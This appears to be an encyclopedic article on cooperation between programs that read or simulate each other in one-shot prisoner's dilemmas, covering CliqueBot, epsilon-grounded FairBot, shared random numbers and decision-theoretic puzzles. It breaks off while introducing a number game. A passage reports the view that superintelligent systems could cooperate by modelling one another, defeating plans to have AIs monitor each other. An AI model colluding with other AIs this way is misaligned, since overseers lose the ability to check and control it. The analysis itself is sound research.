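# Simulating another agent's decision procedure as a route to cooperation between AI systems

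## The prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other

Cooperation by mutual simulation is a proposed way for two AI systems that meet only once to work together without a contract or a higher authority. Each system runs the other's decision procedure, the computation that turns an agent's knowledge and goals into an action, and cooperates if it finds that the procedure is of a suitable kind. The proposal draws on two literatures that developed largely separately. One is the game theory of computer programs that can read each other's source code, which dates back to the 1980s. The other is a dispute in decision theory over how a rational agent should act when it faces a copy of itself. Both use the prisoner's dilemma as their standard case.

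### The one-shot dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

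| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a choice that produces these payoffs. Each player can either take 1 for itself or give 3 to the other. If one takes while the other gives, the taker ends up with 4 and the giver with nothing.

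Defection dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more points whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator it earns 4 instead of 3, and against a defector 1 instead of 0, so a player can decide without any opinion about the other. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists two further arguments for defecting. Defection guarantees at least 1, whereas cooperation may yield 0. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Yet if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

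Players usually sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by playing it repeatedly. If they expect to keep meeting, each can make cooperation worthwhile for the other by threatening to defect in later rounds. But Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Repetition also doesn't help if the number of rounds is fixed and known. The last round is then a one-shot game, so both players defect in it. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

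Conitzer and Oesterheld also give an example closer to ordinary life. Two charitable funds are each about to spend their final $10,000. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar and cleaning the other town's streets at nothing. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. The outcomes are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma, and each fund does better by cleaning its own streets whatever the other does.

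### Programs in place of players

Suppose each fund now hands its decision to an AI system and publishes the system's source code, perhaps because donors ask for transparency. The funds are then playing a program game, in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and chooses an action. The players still receive the payoffs in the table.

Several authors arrived at this setting independently. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard described it in 1988, and learned of McAfee's work only as his own paper was going to press. He took the underlying idea from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players that wear their Gödel numbers (single numbers that encode a whole program) on their foreheads. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) notes that Binmore still regarded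 cooperation in the dilemma as irrational. The present terminology comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no player could raise its own expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs.

This definition requires rational choice only from the people who submit the programs, not from the programs themselves. The two simplest programs, which Barasz and colleagues call CooperateBot and DefectBot, ignore the opponent's code and always cooperate or always defect. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium, since no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium even when programs can read each other's source code, but the program game is interesting because it adds better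 equilibria.

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all found essentially the same program for reaching one of them. Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot, and its whole content is a single rule:

```
if the opponent's source code is identical to mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

When two copies of CliqueBot meet, their texts match, so both cooperate and earn 3. If one player submitted any other program, the texts would differ, the remaining CliqueBot would defect, and the new program could earn at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the two copies are in equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable in the sense of Barasz and colleagues, meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. This is because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which also cooperate.

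Howard showed that a program can follow this rule without containing an endless series of copies of itself, each inside the last. His program stores the text of its instructions once, as data, and checks that the opponent consists of those instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. He printed a working 37-line version in BASIC. In Tennenholtz's version, the machine supplies both programs as files, so the program only has to compare the two files.

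Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copies of such a program and five unconditional defectors all play one another once. On the payoffs in the table, each defector scores 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each self-recognising program scores 3 points against each of its four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 17. (With Howard's own payoffs, where mutual cooperation is worth 2, the totals are 13 and 9.) The argument that defection always does better still holds for a choice of action against a fixed opponent, but in this tournament the opponent's action depends on the program it reads.

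CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares texts. Howard noticed that anyone could add extra spaces to his program, adjust the stored copy to match, and get a new program that cooperates with copies of itself but not with the original. The two would defect against each other and earn 1 each, even though they differ only in spacing. In Oesterheld's variant, one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

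One possible repair is for a program to carry a list of acceptable source codes. Another, which Howard suggested, is to compare only the subroutine that the opponent uses for this particular game, so that programs that differ elsewhere could recognise each other. Either way, the programmers must agree in advance on what counts as a match. That may be easy for two people who can talk beforehand, but it is much harder for two AI systems that separate teams built at different times. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that even the two charitable funds would probably run different code, because each would need routines for its own causes.

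Tennenholtz also proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, which states that any achievable combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could secure when all the others try to punish it. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, so there is an equilibrium, described by Oesterheld, in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With the payoffs in the table, the first player averages 3.4 and the second 1.8. The second player accepts this because the first player's program defects against any program other than the agreed one, which would leave the second player with at most 1. The ability to read code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine how the gains are divided, and two players who each write a program for a different division may end up punishing each other.

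### Reasoning about a copy

CliqueBot cooperates with its copy because a programmer wrote that rule into it. We can't infer from this whether an agent that reasons for itself, and wants only its own payoff, would have reason to do the same.

Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966 that fully rational players in the same position would cooperate. On his argument, they would reach the same conclusion, just as two good students given the same sum reach the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each player prefers mutual cooperation. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the argument famous as "superrationality" in his *Scientific American* columns, including *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983). He held that players had enough reason to cooperate if they knew that they reasoned alike. Howard reports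 that most players in Hofstadter's own tournament defected.

The premise is doubtful for humans, since nobody knows how closely a stranger's reasoning resembles their own. It is more plausible for software, because developers routinely copy programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect that an AI agent may well face a copy of itself, or a near-copy produced by the same training method and similar data. What the agent should then do depends on the decision theory it follows.

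An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal consequences. It defects even against an exact copy of itself. Its choice does not cause the copy's choice, so it treats the copy's choice as fixed, and defection earns one point more whatever that choice is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories that includes timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. In these theories, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* explains this with two pocket calculators, one on Earth and one on Mars. Both show 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, although no signal passes between them, and it would be a mistake to suppose that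 one could show 5 while the other still showed 4. An LDT agent reasons about its copy in the same way. If its procedure outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets 3, whereas if the output is "defect", both defect and the agent gets 1, so it cooperates.

LDT agents do not cooperate with every opponent. Arbital's introduction has them defect against CooperateBot, which it likens to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock cooperates whatever they do, so cooperating with it gives up a point for nothing. They also have no reason to cooperate with a CDT agent, since it would defect and leave them with 0. For two LDT agents that are not copies of each other, the introduction recommends cooperation if each knows that the other is an LDT agent, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

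### The proposal

A CDT agent can defect in a one-shot dilemma without examining its opponent, but an LDT agent's best choice depends on what kind of agent it faces. It has to distinguish copies of itself and other LDT agents from CDT agents, DefectBots and CooperateBots, and checking whether an opponent's source code matches its own identifies only exact copies.

An AI agent could simulate another to learn what kind of decision procedure it uses, and cooperate if it is the right kind. Human players have no real equivalent of this, but an AI agent's source code may be known to others, who could then run it and predict its actions accurately. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) that this could make trust easier to establish. In a 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues describe the simplest form of the idea, in which one player simulates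 the other and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. The opponent knows this, which is supposed to give it a reason to cooperate. They present this as an intuition that needs rigorous analysis.

In that simple form, the simulation yields only an action. The proposal requires more than that, because very different procedures can produce the same action. An opponent that cooperates in a simulation may be a CooperateBot or an agent that cooperates only because it expects cooperation in return, and an LDT agent would treat the two differently.

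Simulation also faces a technical obstacle, which Howard described in 1988. If each program begins by running the other, each simulation contains a further simulation, and neither program ever reaches a decision. Later authors found ways around this regress. For example, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it doesn't need to run the opponent.

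Writers on AI risk are more likely than others to expect advanced AI systems to cooperate in some such way. Scott Alexander describes the mechanism informally in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Two players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but each has a supercomputer with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. At first each sees that the other plans to defect, and so plans to defect too. Then one of them thinks of a deal in which both cooperate. That player runs the simulation to check whether the other would accept the deal and keep to it, the other does the same, and both cooperate. Alexander stresses that no trust is necessary, since each already knows what the other will do. The essay, published on April Fools' Day as half-serious theology, goes on to imagine superintelligences in different universes bargaining in the same way.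 The story assumes that the simulations are perfect and that they finish running even though each contains the other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the originators of logical decision theory, expects that superintelligent systems would cooperate with one another even if people had arranged matters so that they ought to defect, because each could model the others' probable reasoning. Humans would be excluded because they could not model the systems in the same depth. If he is right, a plan to keep powerful AI systems in check by having them watch one another may well fail. Proponents have demonstrated less than this so far. Barasz and colleagues' paper, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, proves that certain simple programs cooperate without being copies of each other. Arbital's introduction describes agents on a blockchain that reason their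 way to mutual trust as "a bit of a stretch" as a realistic and important application.

Cooperation also depends on whether the owners of AI systems want others to read them. Oesterheld notes that trading firms already let algorithms make decisions on both sides of a market but keep the code secret, because one firm's gain is usually another's loss and disclosure would only help a competitor. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides can gain from openness, provided they disclose the code that actually makes the decision.

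Discussions of the proposal sometimes call the right kind of procedure a "clean" decision theory. The term is not standard in game theory or decision theory and has no settled definition. Here it loosely means a procedure whose choice depends on the other agent's choice in a known way, with no hidden exceptions. This definition could be made exact in several ways, but even the loose version rules out both CooperateBot and DefectBot, since neither program's choice depends on what the other agent does.

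## Simulating the other agent to learn its action

The most direct way for a program to make its cooperation depend on the other player is to run that player's program and copy the result. In the sketch below, "me" stands for the program's own source code.

```
run the opponent's program against me
return whatever it returns
```

This works if one player publishes the program first, because the other player then chooses between mutual cooperation, worth 3, and mutual defection, worth 1. But as Oesterheld explained to Filan, the scheme fails when both players submit such a program. Program A begins by running B against A, the simulated B begins by running A against B, and so on, in the regress that Howard described.

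A working version has to stop the regress and also ensure that the result is cooperation. Stopping the regress is not enough because, if A copies B and B copies A, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the rules, and nothing in the two programs determines which one results.

### Ending the regress with a random draw

ε-grounded FairBot, the program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), achieves both with one extra line. Here ε is a small probability, such as 0.01.

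```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent's program against me
           and return whatever it returns
```

Suppose that two copies of the program, A and B, play each other. With probability 0.01, A cooperates without simulating B. Otherwise it simulates B playing against A and copies B's action. The simulated B follows the same rule with its own random draw, so it either cooperates or simulates another copy of A, which makes another draw. Eventually one of these draws succeeds, and the program at that depth cooperates. Each program above it then copies the action of the one it simulated, up to the real A. The chain can end only when a program cooperates, so A always cooperates. The real B runs its own chain of simulations and also cooperates.

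The chain contains exactly k nested calls if k draws in a row fail and the next one succeeds, which happens with probability (1−ε)ᵏε. The average number of calls is (1−ε)/ε, or 99 when ε is 0.01. About one run in a hundred needs more than 458. The chain ends with probability 1, because the chance of k failures in a row approaches zero as k grows. A smaller ε makes the program cooperate with defectors less often but also run more slowly, with an average of 999 calls when ε is 0.001.

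Filan thought this wasteful, since the two programs go back and forth many times without gaining any new information. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could avoid most of the work. If it detected that both programs were ε-grounded FairBots, it could draw the length of the chain at random and return "cooperate" without running either program, because every level passes on the "cooperate" from the bottom. This shortcut depends on recognising the structure of the opponent's code, which simulation otherwise makes unnecessary.

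### Why cooperation is the best reply

ε-grounded FairBot forms an equilibrium with itself only if no other program can earn more than 3 against it. This is easy to check because each player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself.

Let c be the probability that some opponent cooperates when it plays ε-grounded FairBot. FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε, and with probability 1−ε it copies a simulated opponent that cooperates with probability c. Its total probability of cooperating is therefore ε + (1−ε)c. The opponent's expected payoff is

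3[ε + (1−ε)c] + (1−c) = 1 + 3ε + (2−3ε)c.

An opponent that always defects has c = 0 and earns 1 + 3ε, which is 1.03 when ε is 0.01. One that always cooperates has c = 1 and earns 3. When ε is below 2/3, the coefficient of c is positive, so the opponent's payoff rises with its probability of cooperating, and always cooperating is the best reply. At exactly 2/3, the opponent earns 3 whatever it does. Above 2/3, FairBot cooperates unconditionally so often that always defecting is the best reply.

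The calculation assumes that the opponent cooperates as often in the real game as in the simulation. An opponent that could tell the two apart might cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

The two players do not have to use the same ε. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) states the result for any two values from 0 to 2/3, provided that at least one is above 0. So even the pure copying program (ε = 0) cooperates with a partner that makes the random draw. Differences in the programs' spacing or wording don't matter either, because FairBot responds only to what the opponent does when it runs. The same note proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with several programs that rely on proofs instead of simulation. However, CliqueBot defects against ε-grounded FairBot, which then copies the defection 99% of the time.

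### NicerBot

Others had much the same idea before Oesterheld published it. Participants in online discussions of tournaments between programs had suggested it by 2013, and Jessica Taylor later described a version called NicerBot that consults a reflective oracle instead of running the opponent. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when that program consults the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases.

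NicerBot cooperates unconditionally with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. If two NicerBots meet and each cooperates with probability p, then p = ε + (1−ε)p, and the only solution is p = 1. Without the ε, the equation would be p = p, which every probability satisfies, so an oracle could consistently report that both programs defect. So the random draw is useful even when there is no regress to stop, because it rules out every outcome except cooperation.

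*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a post that proposes an alternative, objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. This is correct for the program the post describes, which cooperates with a probability ε *higher* than its opponent's. An opponent that cooperates 99% of the time against that program still receives certain cooperation, so it earns 3.01 on average, compared with 3 for always cooperating. Taylor's version avoids this problem because it mixes ε with the opponent's probability instead of adding it. If an opponent drops from 100% to 99% cooperation, Taylor's NicerBot lowers its own by almost a full percentage point. The opponent loses about 0.03 from that reduction and gains only 0.01 from defecting. Taylor's NicerBot gives its opponents the same payoffs as ε-grounded FairBot, so the derivation above applies to both.

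### Tit for tat in a single round

Tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld argues that ε-grounded FairBot is the one-shot counterpart of tit for tat. Its outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, when there is nothing to copy yet, and its simulation of the opponent corresponds to looking at the opponent's last move.

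The payoffs are also alike. If a repeated game ends after each round with probability 0.01, it lasts 100 rounds on average. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat scores 0 in the first round while the defector scores 4, and both score 1 in every later round. On average, the defector ends up with 103 points and tit for tat with 99, or 1.03 and 0.99 per round. DefectBot and ε-grounded FairBot have the same expected payoffs when they meet once with ε at 0.01.

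Oesterheld generalises this into a recipe called the ε-grounded πBot, where π is any strategy for a repeated game that responds only to the opponent's previous move. The program plays the strategy's opening move with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and responds as the strategy would. He proves that the program inherits properties of the strategy, including how far an opponent can exploit it. However, many strategies need more than the opponent's last move. Grim trigger, for example, defects forever once the opponent has defected, so it needs the whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch needs the player's own last move as well as the opponent's. The original recipe can't reproduce either strategy, since it runs only one simulation.

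### Cooperating with CooperateBot

Like tit for tat, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with an opponent that would cooperate whatever it did. Against CooperateBot, it earns 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. An LDT agent would defect here, and Filan called FairBot's behaviour "pretty sad".

Oesterheld replied in 2026 that it is not obvious how serious the problem is, because that depends on who the opponents are likely to be. If most of them are inanimate, like Arbital's rock, cooperating with them is a waste. But if an opponent was submitted by someone who knows the literature, an apparent CooperateBot may be part of a larger scheme. For example, he described a player who chooses a program at random from a series. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on.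 Anyone who defects against one program in the series loses the cooperation of the next.

Suppose the ladder has no top and each program on it is 1−ε times as likely as the one below. Defecting against a given program gains 1 point if that program is submitted, but loses 3 points if the next one up is submitted instead, which is 1−ε times as likely. Defecting therefore raises the expected score only if 1 > 3(1−ε), so ε must be above 2/3, the same threshold as for ε-grounded FairBot. When ε is small, the best reply to this player cooperates with every program on the ladder, including CooperateBot.

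Oesterheld did not think such ladders are common. He guessed that perhaps 30% of the entries in an actual tournament would not work, for instance because they only check whether the opponent's code contains a particular word. A competitor should try to exploit those. He imagined a tournament that reveals who wrote each program, in which an entry could treat a CooperateBot from a specialist in program equilibrium with more suspicion than one from a beginner. Filan worried that programmers would write this check differently, and that some would get it wrong.

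Even where exploiting CooperateBot is desirable, it's hard to do in a principled way. A program needs to find out whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. In a repeated game, a player can test this by defecting in one round, say round 20, and seeing how the opponent responds. In a single encounter, the program acts only once, and its code already determines that action (or its probability), so it is unclear what it would mean for the program to have acted differently. Simulating the opponent against a version of the program that defects doesn't answer the question, because that version is a different program and the opponent can see the difference in their code.

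Programmers can instead add checks for whether the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, or whether it ever uses its opponent's source code. Oesterheld thought that such checks would help to win tournaments but called them "hacky", since each catches only certain kinds of CooperateBot. A cleaner solution may be possible in games where programs can run each other but can't read each other's code. There, a program could replace every call that the opponent makes to it with a fixed action and check how the opponent responds.

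*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* instead supposes that each player receives an accurate prediction of the other's action, along with the other's prediction of its own action, the prediction inside that prediction, and so on. These predictions form a string of letters. A string beginning with C, D, C describes an opponent that cooperates even though it predicts defection, and the post gives a program that defects when given such a string. The program exploits CooperateBot, cooperates with copies of itself and never cooperates more often than its opponent does. But the predictions come from outside the program, and a commenter pointed out that real agents would have to compute them themselves.

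### More than two players

A program would have to run two simulations to check two things about its opponent, and a program with two opponents would have reason to simulate both, so in either case the calls multiply. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works through the three-player case.

If every program simulates both of its opponents with probability 1−ε, each call makes 2−2ε new calls on average. With ε at 0.01 that is 1.98, so the average number of calls nearly doubles at each level and reaches about 926 at the tenth. Let h be the probability that a call eventually returns an answer. A call returns at once with probability ε, and otherwise both of the calls it makes have to return, so h = ε + (1−ε)h². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1−ε), and h is the smaller one when ε is below 1/2. With ε at 0.01, h is about 1%, so most runs never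 finish.

Raising ε to 1/2 or more would make the programs halt, but at least half the time they would then cooperate without simulating the opponent. With n opponents, each call leads to an average of n(1−ε) others, as the post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes, so ε would have to be even higher with more opponents, and at least 0.9 with ten.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 point to everyone, including itself, and each defector keeps 2 points. If each program copies a randomly chosen opponent, cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε up to 1/3. The punishment is to defect, which falls on everyone, so it doesn't matter who defected first.

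In other games, the punishment has to target the right player. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 points to everyone or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only punish, by moving 3 points from one of them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may be greedy, or it may be retaliating because it saw player 3 defect in its own simulation. With only one simulation, player 1 can't tell which of them to punish. Cooper and colleagues show that no version of the original recipe sustains cooperation in this game.

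### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling how deep the simulations go. They give each program a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. Its inputs then determine everything it does, and a program that simulates another can choose which list to give it. This lets the simulating program influence when the simulated one stops. Ordinary programs can't do this because they make each random draw afresh.

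Each program first counts how many numbers come before the first one that is smaller than ε. If the count is zero, it plays its opening move. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so the program runs everyone twice:

- on the list without its first two numbers, which begins with 0.04, so that everyone plays an opening move
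- on the list without its first number, which begins 0.35, 0.04, so that everyone responds to those opening moves

The program now has a record of two imaginary rounds and chooses its action as if it were in the third. The process has to end because each simulated program receives a shorter list than the program that called it.

If all the programs receive the same list, they all reconstruct the same history. Their single encounter corresponds to the last round of a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. Programs can use grim trigger or any other strategy that depends on the full record, and in the three-player example player 1 can look up who defected first. The number of calls still grows exponentially if each program runs every simulation from scratch, but most simulations are duplicates. A program that stores its results needs only one simulation per player for each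 imaginary round, or about 297 on average for three players when ε is 0.01.

For programs that share random numbers, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's, except that each player must get strictly more than it could secure under punishment, and ε must be small enough. Their programs achieve this range of outcomes just by running each other, without comparing texts as Tennenholtz's programs had to. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about such theorems because they allow many outcomes in which some player does very badly.

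The programs also need more coordination than the original ε-grounded FairBot. The correspondence with a repeated game holds only if they share a source of random numbers and use the same ε, although they still halt if their values of ε differ. They must also punish any player whose choice depends on random numbers of its own. In Oesterheld's example, a thief picks one of 20 targets by a private draw. The others can't predict which target to guard, so the simplest defence is to punish the private draw itself.

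A central party could supply the shared list. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that each player put a random number, or seed, in its program, and that the programs combine these seeds to generate the list. No player could bias the result if the others chose their seeds at random. But a finite seed can produce only a limited number of lists, so there would be a longest possible history. A program that detected it had reached that point could defect safely, because no other program could be simulating it. Longer seeds make this limit harder and less profitable to exploit.

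DiGiovanni and Clifton had proposed a related fix in 2023, in which a shared device makes all simulations at the same depth stop together. Their programs can also read the exact probabilities with which the others choose each action, whereas Cooper and colleagues' programs are given only the actions.

### Private random numbers

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to feed its own to the programs it simulates, so it reconstructs a history that the other players don't see. One program may find that a third player defected and punish it, while another finds that everyone cooperated.

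This does no harm in some games. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for outcomes the players can reach by randomising independently, their folk theorem still holds whenever each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. This is because it doesn't matter in such games whether the punishments coincide. The prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here is one such game, and so is the three-player example above, in which cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε below 1/6.

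They show with a story that it fails in general. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces to share. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Pirates can also hire a lawyer, and if two of them do, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does. One lawyer has no effect on a defector, so the other two pirates have to hire lawyers at the same time.

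They can do this with a shared list, since both see the same defection, but not with private lists. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4 and arranges its draws so that each of the others detects a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of what the other detects and of whether the first pirate really defects. The first pirate then averages 10.75 gold pieces if both others respond to a detected defection by hiring a lawyer, and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting. Both are more than the 10 it would get by cooperating, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

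This could have been a weakness of one particular design, so Cooper and colleagues also consider a much wider class of programs, which they call simulationist. These programs use the other programs only by running them, either against each other or against further simulationist programs. The class excludes programs that punish others by refusing to halt. Each simulationist program can be thought of as having a random depth, the number of layers of simulation below it. A player can submit a program that defects only when its depth is large, and the other programs can detect this only if they are deeper still. In the pirate game, deterring the first pirate from doing this requires the second pirate's program to be deeper than the first's at least three quarters of the time. Deterring the second requires the first's program to be deeper still, just as often. The required depths increase without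 limit, so no random depth can satisfy all the requirements. Simulation with private random numbers therefore can't reproduce the whole of Tennenholtz's theorem.

Some simulationist programs nevertheless do better than others. Cooper and colleagues describe a trust game in which player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep everything, or be fair and return $4. If player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair, player 2 can profit by being greedy a quarter of the time. It then averages $2.25, compared with $2 for always being fair. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the same policy earns player 2 only about $1.69. Fair sharing is then an equilibrium, in which player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4 and simulates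 nobody.

Cooper and colleagues do not know exactly which outcomes simulationist programs can reach without shared random numbers. For two players, their negative result does not rule out a large class of efficient outcomes, but they have not proved that programs can achieve them. They sketch a candidate program that takes several independent samples of the early imaginary rounds, and conjecture what it could achieve. Oesterheld still listed the two-player question as open in 2026.

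### What the simulation leaves out

ε-grounded FairBot responds in the same way to CooperateBot, to another FairBot and to a program that cooperates with anyone whose source code has an "a" as its fifth character, provided that they cooperate with it. For sustaining cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma this is often an advantage. As Cooper and colleagues point out, simulation works even on a large neural network whose behaviour nobody can explain, and about which it may be impossible to prove anything.

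An agent could try to learn what kind of decision procedure it faces by running the opponent against other programs as well. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* tests this idea with a program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent doesn't exploit CooperateBot. The test correctly approves ε-grounded FairBot after two nested calls. But the post also gives a program that defeats the test by first calling its own opponent with an empty input instead of source code. CooperateBot ignores its input and cooperates, so the program cooperates in return and passes the test. The testing program crashes when it tries to run the empty input, and the other program responds by defecting. It earns 4 and the testing program earns 0.

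The post concludes that an opponent can always tell a test against a naive program from the real game, because it can read the code of whatever it is playing. ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem by running the opponent against FairBot's own code. This shows how the opponent acts towards FairBot, but not which features of FairBot led to that action.

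## Why it can be costly to learn the other agent's action first

ε-grounded FairBot can safely find out what its opponent does because its programmer has already fixed the response, which is to copy it. An agent that works out for itself which action pays best has no such instruction. If it simulates the opponent to the end and finds that the opponent cooperates, it can earn 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. An opponent that foresees this will defect. The simulator may therefore do better if it stops the simulation before an action comes out.

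### How knowing the action removes the reason to cooperate

Suppose an LDT agent meets an opponent that reasons much as it does, and expects their choices to match with probability 0.9. Cooperating then yields an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. The agent therefore cooperates, as it would at any match probability above 2/3. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, likewise hold that a 90% chance of a match is enough to make cooperation prudent.

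If the agent runs the simulation to the end and learns that the opponent cooperates, it assigns probability 1 to the opponent cooperating, whether it supposes that it will itself cooperate or defect. Like a CDT agent, it now treats the opponent's choice as fixed, so it defects whichever action it has learned. The same thing happens to an agent that reasons by proof. Once it has proved that the opponent cooperates, it can also prove "if I defect, the opponent cooperates", because a proven statement follows from any assumption.

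Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, described this problem in an online discussion in 2009. In his example, two agents with similar but not identical procedures play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and one has enough computing power to simulate the other. After the simulation it knows the other's move, so it no longer sees any correlation between the two choices, and it defects. The weaker agent expects this and defects as well. Both earn 1, although two agents unable to simulate each other might have cooperated.

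According to a standard result in decision theory, free information never lowers an agent's expected payoff if the agent's surroundings don't react to whether it looks. The result doesn't apply to Dai's example, where the opponent defects because it expects the simulation to take place.

### Agent simulates predictor

In April 2010 Gary Drescher reduced the difficulty to a problem called "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one holding $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is accurate, agents that take one box get $1,000,000 and agents that take both get $1,000. An LDT agent takes one box, for much the same reason that it cooperates with a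 copy of itself.

In Drescher's variant, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it knows which decision theory the agent follows and how powerful it is. The agent can fully simulate the predictor and learn its prediction. The agent then knows what is in the closed box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the contents are. The predictor can work this out without following the agent's reasoning in detail, so it predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the closed one empty. The agent learns that the box is empty, takes both and gets $1,000. A weaker agent, which the predictor could count on to take only the closed box, would have received $1,000,000.

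Vladimir Slepnev formalized the problem in 2011. In models of this kind, the agent and the predictor both search for mathematical proofs, and the result depends on what the agent can prove about the predictor as well as on how long it can compute. If the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor, it can prove that the predictor is reliable and that taking one box goes with a full box, so it takes one. If it has weaker axioms but can search through longer proofs, it can calculate what the predictor will do but can't prove that the prediction is sound, so it takes both boxes.

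Some people regard the problem as unfair. The opening post of *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* assumes that a fair problem rewards an agent only for what it decides, not how it decides. Drescher's predictor seems to break this rule, because it can predict only agents below a certain level of complexity. One participant, apparently Dai, replied that a problem is worth solving if it captures something about real situations, as this one does about bargaining. Another pointed out that the unfairness disappears if the problem is repeated many times and the predictor learns from earlier rounds. After enough rounds, only the agent's behaviour matters, and an agent that always takes both boxes will find the closed one empty.

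### The number game

A game that Soares and Fallenstein describe shows the link with bargaining more clearly. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives its own number in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the human completely.

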